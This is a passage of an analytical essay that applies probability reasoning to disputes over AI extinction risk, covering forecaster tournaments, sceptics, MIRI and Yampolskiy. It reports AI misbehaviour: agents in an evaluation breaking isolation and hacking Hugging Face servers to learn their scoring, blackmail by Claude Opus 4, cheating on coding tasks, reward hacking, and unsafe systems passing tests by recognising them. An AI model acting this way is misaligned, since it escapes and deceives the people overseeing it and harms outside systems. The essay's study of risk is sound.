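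The institute therefore ran a second project in the spring of 2023, described in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). It brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mainly superforecasters. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, the participants expected the answer to one of their top questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

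Arithmetic partly explains why the sceptics seem immovable. By the 1 in *x* limit, someone who puts the risk at 0.12% should give at most a 1.2% chance that their estimate will ever reach 10%. It is more revealing to ask what they would believe if the evaluator did reach that conclusion. A sceptic who thinks this has a 20% chance of happening, and would then put the risk at 2%, should already put it at no less than 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%, more than three times the group's estimate. A sceptic who says the finding would change nothing has to explain why it would be just as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one.

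The two groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result. These outcomes are broader than extinction, so the figures do not imply that the groups would agree about extinction alone. But people who give such outcomes a 30% chance have not ruled out disaster in principle. Their low estimate for 2100 depends heavily on their view of the timing, which events could show to be wrong.

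The tournament's superforecasters therefore pass the tests that concern numbers and named observations. Their result on the test of conduct depends on how they responded when AI progressed faster than they expected.

### What underestimating progress shows

According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved. The experts had also underestimated progress.

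In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most but still underestimated progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September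 2026.

These are forecasts of capability and revenue. To see how they bear on extinction, let A be the claim that people build AI capable of destroying humanity by 2100, and X the claim that it does so. Then

P(X) = P(A) × P(X given A)

Suppose a superforecaster's 0.4% came from a 40% chance of A and a 1% chance of X given A. Progress could at most make A certain, which would raise their credence in X to 1%. To reach 10%, they would have to change their mind about what capable AI would do, and a FrontierMath score is weak evidence about that. But if their 0.4% came from a 4% chance of A and a 10% chance of X given A, progress alone could take them to 10%. Evidence about capability can never multiply the estimate by more than 1/P(A), so working out how far the past two years should have moved a sceptic requires asking them for the two factors separately.

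Progress may also affect the second factor. If capable AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2070, people have 40 fewer years to learn how to control it. The errors may also have a common source. A forecaster who expects slow change in both benchmarks and extinction risk has learned that this expectation misled them at least once. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP and employment by now. Sceptics can fairly take this as evidence that a technology's effects lag well behind its capabilities.

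A fair test of conduct would therefore require asking the same superforecasters the same question about 2100 again, along with their credence in A. Newer estimates by other people cannot replace this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert panel that put the probability of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The panel, the event and the dates all differ from the tournament's, so comparing these figures with the old 3% does not show whether anyone changed their mind.

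### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, an independent evaluator, found that hundreds of them had communicated and joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluators scored them.

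Worried observers see agents that escaped their confines, cooperated without permission and pursued something their developers did not want. They worry that if this happens with systems people can still stop, it may also happen with systems people cannot stop. Sceptics can reply that the agents were hacking because that was their task, that they were pursuing better scores rather than power, and that people found out and investigated. Interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan discusses what the rogue-agent incidents did and did not show, and still thinks the doomers are wrong.

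The disagreement is about a likelihood ratio. Suppose a worried observer thinks an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now if AI will cause extinction, and a 20% chance if it will not. The ratio is then 3, so someone who starts at 0.4% should move to about 1.2%. Suppose a sceptic agrees with the 60% but thinks such incidents had a 50% chance of happening even if AI will not cause extinction, because careless testing is common. The ratio is then 1.2, and 0.4% becomes about 0.5%. Both answers are coherent. In either case the sceptic stays far below 10%, but cannot say that the incident counts in favour of safety.

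The break-in is stronger evidence against some reasons for scepticism than it is evidence that AI will cause extinction. It greatly weakens the argument that AI systems only do what people tell them, but it does little to weaken the argument that humans would notice and intervene. People who were calm for the second reason may even feel encouraged.

People are also choosing these likelihoods after the event, when it is easy to pick convenient ones. They could choose them in advance for the next incident. The institute's new dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, publishes AI models' forecasts of disasters that AI might cause. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) explains that the smallest of these disasters would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, while the largest would kill a tenth of humanity. People would survive to observe the smaller disasters, so a sceptic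 could say today how far each would move their estimate.

That calls for conditional forecasts, such as how much the chance of extinction would rise if an AI system killed a thousand people by 2030. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, so for now the sceptics have to supply these numbers themselves.

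### Worried experts and failed prophets

Some sceptics have said they would take the risk seriously once experts did, as in the example from Carlsmith. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Anyone who set that condition should now either revise their estimate or explain why the condition was a bad one.

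One possible explanation is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products' power or to obtain regulations that shut out competitors. Alexander answers that researchers without ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This removes much of the suspicion of dishonesty, but honest people can share a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that believing AI can change the world is a main reason people enter the field, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief.

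In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) compares those who warn about AI with earlier movements that expected the end of the world, and with the writers who used computer models in the 1970s to predict overpopulation and collapse. In his view, numbers and simulations gave their fears an "illusory objectivity".

If some people always predict doom, their alarm was probable whether or not AI is dangerous, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. That is a good reason to discount the alarm, but discounting it cannot justify an estimate of the risk lower than the one held before anyone raised it. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.4% on other grounds and ignores every warning is still at 0.4%. The failed predictions of famine are evidence about the people who predict catastrophes, but hardly any evidence about what a machine more capable than humans would do.

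### Pinker and the preposterous scenarios

The psychologist Steven Pinker was sceptical about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and defended his position in two essays in the autumn of 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, he stands by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that story an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors.

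Pinker is right that any story this detailed is improbable, but he also needs a reason to doubt all the other stories. He has offered some. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes his view that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that it is limited by knowledge it can get only through observation and experiment. If so, no machine could, by thought alone, devise a plan that defeats humanity.

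Alexander replies with a list of Pinker's doubts about AI progress. In 2022, when GPT-3 could not add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures. In 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 solved the trophy problem easily, and Alexander credits a later internal OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the quotations, but Pinker did make these guesses, and events went against them. His expectation that AI would soon level off has failed the test of conduct.

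His argument about intelligence has held up better than that expectation. A mechanism can become good at more and more problems, so progress alone does not refute the first half. Progress in mathematics is only weak evidence against the second half, because mathematicians can get very far without observing anything. It would be much stronger evidence if AI systems made equally rapid discoveries in biology with very few experiments.

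Pinker also has arguments that do not depend on how capable AI becomes. Shermer (2026) asks in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, a podcast episode with Pinker, whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Robbins (2026) writes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical column, that Pinker also regards AI's reliance on humans for chips and electricity as a safeguard. Agents that sought control of resources in many unrelated tasks would count against the first argument, and chip factories and power stations that ran for months without human workers would count against the second. A person can hold both arguments without being dogmatic if they would accept such evidence.

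Robbins quotes Pinker's description of estimates like Alexander's 25–30% as "moods with decimal points". That may be fair, but Pinker's "preposterous" also expresses a mood, and it gives others no number to check. His dismissal of the particular scenarios passes the test, but that word doesn't show whether evidence could move his prior on the broad claim. Pinker asked in his open letter whether bets shouldn't be about verifiable predictions, and by the same standard he could settle the question by naming a verifiable event that would make him much more worried.

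### Marcus and the year 2030

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) in response to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". They are not superintelligent yet either, though he thinks they presumably will be eventually. Even a superintelligent machine with a motive would have to kill every human, and he says he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how it would.

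These three obstacles are separate, and humanity could survive until 2030 without all of them holding. Each could also visibly weaken before then. Marcus's claim therefore passes, and people far more worried about the long run could accept it. The institute's expert panel gave a catastrophe by 2050 nearly seven times the probability of one by 2030. According to Harford, the AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

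Marcus is undecided about whether AI will cause extinction this century, so it would be a mistake to quote him as saying it never will or to treat his credence as near zero. In June 2023, Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* quoted him as saying "Extinction? I don't know," just after he had described how people might use AI to manipulate markets and how the blame could escalate into nuclear war. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and considers industry self-regulation inadequate.

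Marcus's record on predicting AI capability is a reason for caution about the second obstacle. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt forecast the progress that AI went on to make in mathematics. Todd recalls that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If Marcus was wrong about how soon that would happen, he may also be wrong about how soon machines will become superintelligent, and the case for a near-zero estimate then depends more on the other two obstacles. The lack of a convincing account of how a machine would kill everyone is only modest evidence that it would have no way to do so, because a weaker chess player can't say in advance how a stronger one will win.

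The computer scientist Yann LeCun has also rejected fears of extinction for years. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for their work on neural networks, are now worried. Hinton recently called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable", though he added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. The three know the technology about equally well, so technical knowledge alone evidently does not determine a person's view of the risk. LeCun's rejection does not show how he would respond to evidence. Judging that would require his likelihoods, or an observation that he said beforehand would worry him.

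### How Gowers began to look

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, describes how his own view changed. He says climate change had been his "anxiety of choice", and he had actively resisted thinking about AI. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, because people told him nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

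Like the agent that never tried the right-hand lever, Gowers avoided a test because of what he expected it to bring. But he expected an uncomfortable duty rather than ruin, and an outside event was enough to change his mind. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up his research to work on AI safety, founded an institute for it and asked Gowers to join its advisory panel. Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and decided to find out.

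In January 2025, Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. His main argument then was that an AI would have to be able to want things before it could want to kill everyone, and that it was unclear whether it could. He now calls this a "layer-1" argument, one that occurs to people when they first think about an issue. Layer 2 consists of the standard replies, layer 3 of the replies to those, and so on. Gowers asks other doubters to notice that their layer-1 arguments have replies, which they need to answer, but he does not ask them to agree with him.

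Two things then moved Gowers further towards taking the risk seriously. He read about the Hugging Face incident in detail and found aspects of it more disturbing than he had realised. He also read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in a day. He had expected little of it, partly because of reviews, and it turned out to be better than that. The difference is legitimate evidence, although a skilled writer can also exceed expectations when defending something false. The mere existence of the book's arguments should not have changed his credence, because a book written to persuade people of a danger will contain arguments for it whether or not the danger is real.

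Gowers still describes himself as far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. His prior is movable because of how he responded once he looked into AI risk, and it would be just as movable if he next read a good sceptical book that made him less worried.

### Declining to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor do not say that the risk is near zero. They say that nobody can estimate it well enough for governments to act on the estimate. A forecaster could try to justify a number in three ways, and they argue that none works for AI:

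- **Past cases.** Insurers can predict car accidents from earlier accidents. Extinction by AI has no comparable class of events, and neither animal extinctions nor the Industrial Revolution tells us whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine.
- **Theory.** Astronomers can infer how often huge asteroids strike from how often small ones do, because the same physics governs both. No such theory connects present AI systems with future catastrophes.
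- **Judgement.** Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster's number is a guess, and a good record elsewhere does not help. If someone who was good at calling elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it on the strength of the elections.

They add that a forecaster's record cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. If two forecasters both know the true probabilities, but one never goes below 1%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show which is better by the logarithmic score. This assumes that each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The number is so large because nearly all of those events have probabilities above 1%, where the two forecasters use the same method. In a contest made up only of one-in-a-million events, the second forecaster would say 1% every time, and this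 would already look suspicious after 300 forecasts if none of the events had happened. The obstacle for AI is that nobody can assemble 300 comparable events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons to suspect that published estimates are too high. For example, worried people may be more likely to take up forecasting, and the logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster far more for missing a disaster than for expecting one that does not come. But if no evidence can support a number, then no evidence can show how much lower the estimates should be, so the same argument cannot justify replacing 3% with something near zero.

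Harford shares some of their doubts about whether exchanging such numbers is useful. He recalls a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. Even with an accurate forecast, the company would have planned for the wrong product. Similarly, a government would not know which safeguards to build just because people agreed on a 4% chance of catastrophe.

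A government still has to decide, though, and each decision implies something about the probability. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and the same money would otherwise save 100,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, the measure saves more lives in expectation if

P(extinction) × 0.1 × 8 billion > 100,000

This holds when the probability is above 1 in 8,000. If the government rejects the measure because no estimate is reliable, it acts as if the probability were below that threshold. The superforecasters' median is 30 times higher than the threshold, so a government that believed these sceptical forecasters would pay for a measure that a government with no number would refuse. Declining to give a number can therefore have the same practical effect as giving zero, and the only difference from a missing probability in philosophy is that people bear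 the consequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments owe the public a justification. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden people who stand to benefit from those models. If a state acted on every guessed probability multiplied by eight billion lives, it would also have to prepare for alien invasions. The restriction might do harm too. Marcus fears that talk of doom has already concentrated money and power in a few companies. These are reasons to demand more than an expected-value calculation before accepting a burdensome restriction, whatever the true risk is.

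Doubts about whether any probability of extinction from AI is reliable do not justify doing nothing. Independent investigations of AI incidents, stronger computer security and defences against pandemics are worth paying for even if the chance of extinction is zero, and a government can start on them without estimating it. For a measure whose only benefit is to reduce the risk of extinction, someone who declines to give a number can still say what would change their mind, such as an AI system that resisted repeated attempts to shut it down outside a test. If they can name such an event and would then support the measure, they are open to evidence. If they would respond to every event by repeating that no probability is reliable, evidence could not change their position, just as it could not change a credence of zero.

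## Near-certainty that AI cannot be made safe put to the test

Extreme scepticism about AI safety means believing there is almost no chance that anyone can make advanced AI safe, and so being nearly certain of catastrophe if someone builds it. Someone who is 99.9% sure that AI will wipe out humanity leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, which is lower than the 0.38% chance the median superforecaster gave to extinction. A probability as low as 0.1% needs the same kind of support whether it is for survival or extinction.

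### Who is nearly certain

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded. The "it" in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every ability. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write. It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The argument has four steps: AI progress will not stop at the human level, a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and one with the wrong goals would be lethal. *The Problem* adds that governments can still avert the catastrophe if they act aggressively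 enough.

That is a claim about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence. In October 2026 Soares also put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50%, but said "I don't think it's inevitable" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). The two claims are consistent. For example, if there were a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, and it would almost certainly kill everyone soon afterwards, the chance of extinction would be a little under 60%. One MIRI staff member, speaking only for himself, was less pessimistic than the book's title. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he put the chance of AI ruining the future within a couple of decades at 75%.

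Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the most extreme numbers. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) reports his estimate for the next century as 99.9%, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives it as 99.99%. The chance of survival is ten times lower under the second figure, but people report such extreme numbers too unreliably for the difference to matter much. Axios also quotes estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so most well-known people who worry about AI are far from certain.

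Yampolskiy also differs from MIRI over what might help. MIRI's claim is about present methods, so it allows that better ones could work. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast, that a pause would not be enough and that people must never build general superintelligence. If his 99.9% included the possibility of a ban, a ban would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving humanity. But he describes not building superintelligence as easy, so it is more charitable to read his number, too, as conditional on someone building it.

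### A machine that never fails

Yampolskiy compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and told Info-Tech Research Group that the chance of creating such a "perpetual safety machine" is close to zero. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will encounter malicious people.
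2. To keep them safe for ever, people would have to write the most complex software in history without a single bug, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more.
3. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
4. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it.
5. After a hacked bank account, the owner gets a new password. After extinction, there is no second chance.

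It follows that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety. This is probably true, but nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand for a century either, and Cromwell's rule would forbid certainty about the bridge anyway. To justify a 99.9% chance of extinction, Yampolskiy needs to show that a fatal failure is almost certain. His fourth premise works against this, because if verification can approach certainty, the remaining risk can be small.

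Impossibility theorems have a similar limit. Yampolskiy and Mario Brčić surveyed such results in 2023, and researchers continue to prove new ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) concerns gatekeepers for AI agents. If its theorem is what the title describes, any finite set of rules will miss some safe programs. A gatekeeper could still certify many others, and developers could choose to build only those. Similarly, no program can determine for every other program whether it will stop, but a program that prints one word and ends clearly will.

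Over a long enough period, even a small steady risk adds up to near-certainty. For a 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, the risk would have to be about 6.7% every year. At 1% a year the total is 63%, and at 0.1% a year it is under 10%. The risk may also fall as people learn. If it started at 5% and halved every year, the total would never exceed about 10%. A long period therefore makes catastrophe nearly certain only if people never get much better at preventing it.

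The argument must also get from a bug to the death of everyone, which Fridman called "a big leap" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024). Yampolskiy answered that the damage a failure can do grows with the system's capabilities. That makes a fatal failure possible, but a powerful system can also fail in many non-fatal ways. He gave a better reply on The Great Simplification, where he pointed out that nobody has ever created a safe human either, and that societies cope because people have roughly equal power, so a group can control any one person. A machine a million times smarter would end this balance.

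That depends partly on whether there is one such machine or many, and on whether they would restrain one another. Yampolskiy doubts that they would, because copies of the same model may treat each other as themselves. The agents that joined forces against Hugging Face are some evidence for his view, but they don't show that systems built by rival companies would do the same.

A well-tested law rules out perpetual motion machines, but no such law connects a bug in a very capable AI system with human extinction. A long record of buggy software supports Yampolskiy's third premise, but nearly all of that software did its job without killing anyone.

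### Predictions before the end

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares on different grounds. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and wrote the essay to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about what training does to AI should make testable predictions about the systems people train now, though they accept that nobody can be expected to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

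Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present systems. Their book's online appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the episode in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They write that one would expect this if AI systems had alien drives, but not if it were easy to make them nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is a human failing. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, the user S.K. answers that some of the behaviour is strange by any human standard. GPT-4o, for example, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it.

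Whether these drives are alien or human matters less than it seems. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay points out that a single human who became superintelligent might be disastrous too, because their preferences would differ from everyone else's. But this makes the danger depend on one agent gaining power over all the others, which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

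The list is also weaker evidence than it looks because people with very different expectations could have predicted much of it. Another commenter recalls a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away, so it learned to ride in circles. Researchers who did not expect doom already knew that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards. Claude's cheating on a coding task is evidence against the view that good behaviour would arise without effort, but it barely favours Yudkowsky and Soares's view over the view that such faults will occur and engineers will fix them.

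Barnett and colleagues, in turn, make too much of the lack of AI plots against humanity. They say that if Yudkowsky and Soares were right, people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. S.K. replies that a plot would gain current systems nothing, because none could survive on its own or take over. Axios cites a similar assessment in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that present systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. If a dangerous system would not plot until it had a chance of winning, the absence of plots so far is about equally probable whether or not Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

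Defenders of the book also argue that a person can sometimes predict how a process will end without predicting the steps that lead there. Soares compares his confidence to that of someone who plays chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen and can be sure of losing without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate. Radioactive decay is a clearer example. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸.

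Both comparisons are sound, and both depend on past evidence. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched many other atoms of the same kind, and Carlsen has won thousands of games. Chess players also know that they are in a contest, that only one side can win, and that Carlsen is trying to. Much of what Yudkowsky and Soares have to prove is that people and a superintelligence would be in such a contest, so the chess comparison helps them only with the last of their four steps.

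Another reply on the forum is that some arguments have to be logical rather than empirical. If a person can think of a way for an AI system to deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry about more capable systems, even if no current system does it. This is correct, and it means that a lack of experiments does not make the risk negligible. But being able to imagine a deception shows only that it is possible. It takes much more to show that every superintelligence anyone might build would almost certainly deceive its trainers.

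The charge that pessimism is unfalsifiable does not make optimism better supported. Barnett and colleagues point out that AI systems became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them. But all of those systems were too weak to resist. If optimists and pessimists both predict that weak systems will become more obedient, then that obedience is not evidence for either view about strong systems.

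### When good behaviour proves little

In November 2026 Erdil debated the future of AI with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of "AI 2027" who expects people to lose control of AI unless companies slow down. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) lists among their main disagreements how relevant it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it barely relevant, because developers train a chatbot until it says that it is friendly, so that statement reveals little about its aims.

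Barnett and colleagues object that one could say this of anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence. The example is good, but it supports their opponents on one point. A poisoner would bring cookies too, so the cookies hardly distinguish the two cases. People eat them because they already have a very low prior for poison, from long experience with coworkers. They have no comparable experience with machines more capable than people, so the two sides disagree about what the prior should be.

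Suppose an observer gives odds of 99 to 1 against an AI system being safe, which is a credence of 1% in its safety. A safe system passes a certain kind of test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one that hides its aims passes 80% of the time. Each pass has a likelihood ratio in favour of safety of

0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125

Twenty independent passes in a row have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.125²⁰, or about 10.5. The odds against safety fall from 99 to 1 to about 9.4 to 1, and the observer's credence in safety rises from 1% to 9.6%. Reaching even odds would take 39 straight passes.

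Even a safe system passes all twenty tests only 12% of the time. More typically, it passes 18 and fails two. Each failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.2, or one half, so the whole record has a ratio of only about 2. At that rate, the observer would need about 125 tests of a safe system to reach even odds.

These figures assume that the tests can fail only separately. A sufficiently capable system might instead recognise every test and behave well until the testing was over. Let *e* be the probability that an unsafe system can do this, in which case it passes exactly as often as a safe one. For *n* passes in a row, the ratio becomes

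0.9ⁿ / [*e* × 0.9ⁿ + (1 − *e*) × 0.8ⁿ]

As *n* grows, this approaches the usual ceiling of 1/*e*. The table shows what happens to the observer who started at 1%.

| Chance that an unsafe system recognises every test | Ratio after 20 passes | Credence in safety after 20 passes | Highest credence that more passes can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 9.6% | no limit below 100% |
| 1% | 9.6 | 8.9% | 50% |
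| 10% | 5.4 | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% | 1% |

An observer in the last row can watch a million perfect tests and stay at 1%. This alone does not make the observer dogmatic. Like the judge who thinks guilty and innocent prisoners are equally likely to be afraid, the observer breaks no rule of probability and may be right about what a cunning machine would do. Others can investigate the observer's likelihoods, for example by checking whether AI systems behave differently when they have evidence that nobody is testing them.

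An observer who counts failures as evidence must count passes too. In the worked example, anyone who lets a failure halve the odds of safety must let a pass raise them by an eighth. In the last row of the table, safe and unsafe systems fail equally often, so neither result changes the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares call present systems "noisy sources of evidence", which allows good behaviour to count a little. They can therefore cite their list of misbehaviour, as long as they also raise their odds of safety slightly for each year in which such cases become rarer.

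In 2024 Yampolskiy told Fridman that people might do a good job with GPT-5, 6 and 7, but that this would not solve the problem because the systems would go on improving. In September 2026 he described the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that his 2012 prediction about AI escaping confinement was "spot on". Suppose he thought such an escape had a 90% chance of happening by 2026 if AI is uncontrollable and a 50% chance if it is controllable. The escape then multiplies his odds against control by 1.8. But if every system had stayed confined, he should have divided those odds by 5, reducing them from 999 to 1 to about 200 to 1. If he would not have lowered his odds in that case, he cannot count the escape as confirmation.

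### How reliable the argument has to be

If good behaviour is about equally likely whether or not AI can be made safe, seeing it leaves an observer's credence about where the argument for doom put it. That may be unavoidable when decisive evidence would arrive only with the catastrophe. But the argument might be flawed, and the chance of a flaw limits how confident anyone can be in its conclusion.

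Suppose a sound argument would make catastrophe certain, and an observer would put the risk at 20% if the argument turned out to be flawed. A 10% chance of a flaw then gives

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 20% = 92%

Someone can be 99% certain of doom only if the chance of a flaw in the argument for it is no more than 1 in 80. The limit is 1 in 800 for 99.9% certainty and 1 in 8,000 for 99.99%. Ord and colleagues thought that one mistake in a thousand simple calculations was a reasonable guess. The case for doom is an informal argument about machines that do not exist yet, and well-informed people have disputed it for two decades, so a chance of error as low as 1 in 800 is hard to believe.

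MIRI's four steps lead to a similar result. If each step is 95% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is 81% likely to hold, and if each is 99% likely, the chain is 96% likely to hold. For the chain alone to support 99.9%, each step would have to be about 99.975% likely, but MIRI describes two of them only as "very likely". Other routes to catastrophe, such as people misusing an obedient superintelligence, would raise the total. But Yudkowsky and Soares would then need to argue that one of these routes is almost certain to lead to disaster whenever theirs does not.

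One of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments is meant to rule out a whole class of ways that AI could be made safe. They divide the future into the time before AI is strong enough to kill everyone and the time after. They argue that engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI systems will go through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they are neither easy to shut down nor able to take over the world, and that people can notice and correct problems during this stage. Yudkowsky and Soares answer such points with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, they will act together to roast their captors once they mature.

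The dragon story assumes that the dragons were hostile all along or would become so. Whether early safety lasts is uncertain, so it should be given a probability. Suppose someone allows a 50% chance that engineers can make the intermediate systems truly safe, and a 10% chance that this safety would carry over to superintelligence. That person must give safety at least a 5% chance. To stay at 0.1%, they would have to be almost certain either that engineers cannot make even the intermediate systems safe or that this safety would not carry over.

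The same part of the argument depends on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had many descendants, but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to miss its target in the same way, and write that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could act only on the genome, while gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, and point out that one raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

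A forum commenter replied that developers do not choose those adjustments one by one, but write down a fairly simple measure of success and let an automatic rule make the adjustments. This is a fair answer to the claim about fine control, but it does not restore the comparison with evolution, because developers also choose the data and can rerun the training when they dislike the result. Since the two comparisons are imperfect and point in opposite directions, an observer should be uncertain about how closely an AI's aims will follow its training, and "vanishingly unlikely" is too strong a conclusion to draw from one of them.

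### What the 2026 findings add

In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues published *Teaching Claude Why*, a set of experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models that bear on how well an AI's aims follow its training. After they trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the model's score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

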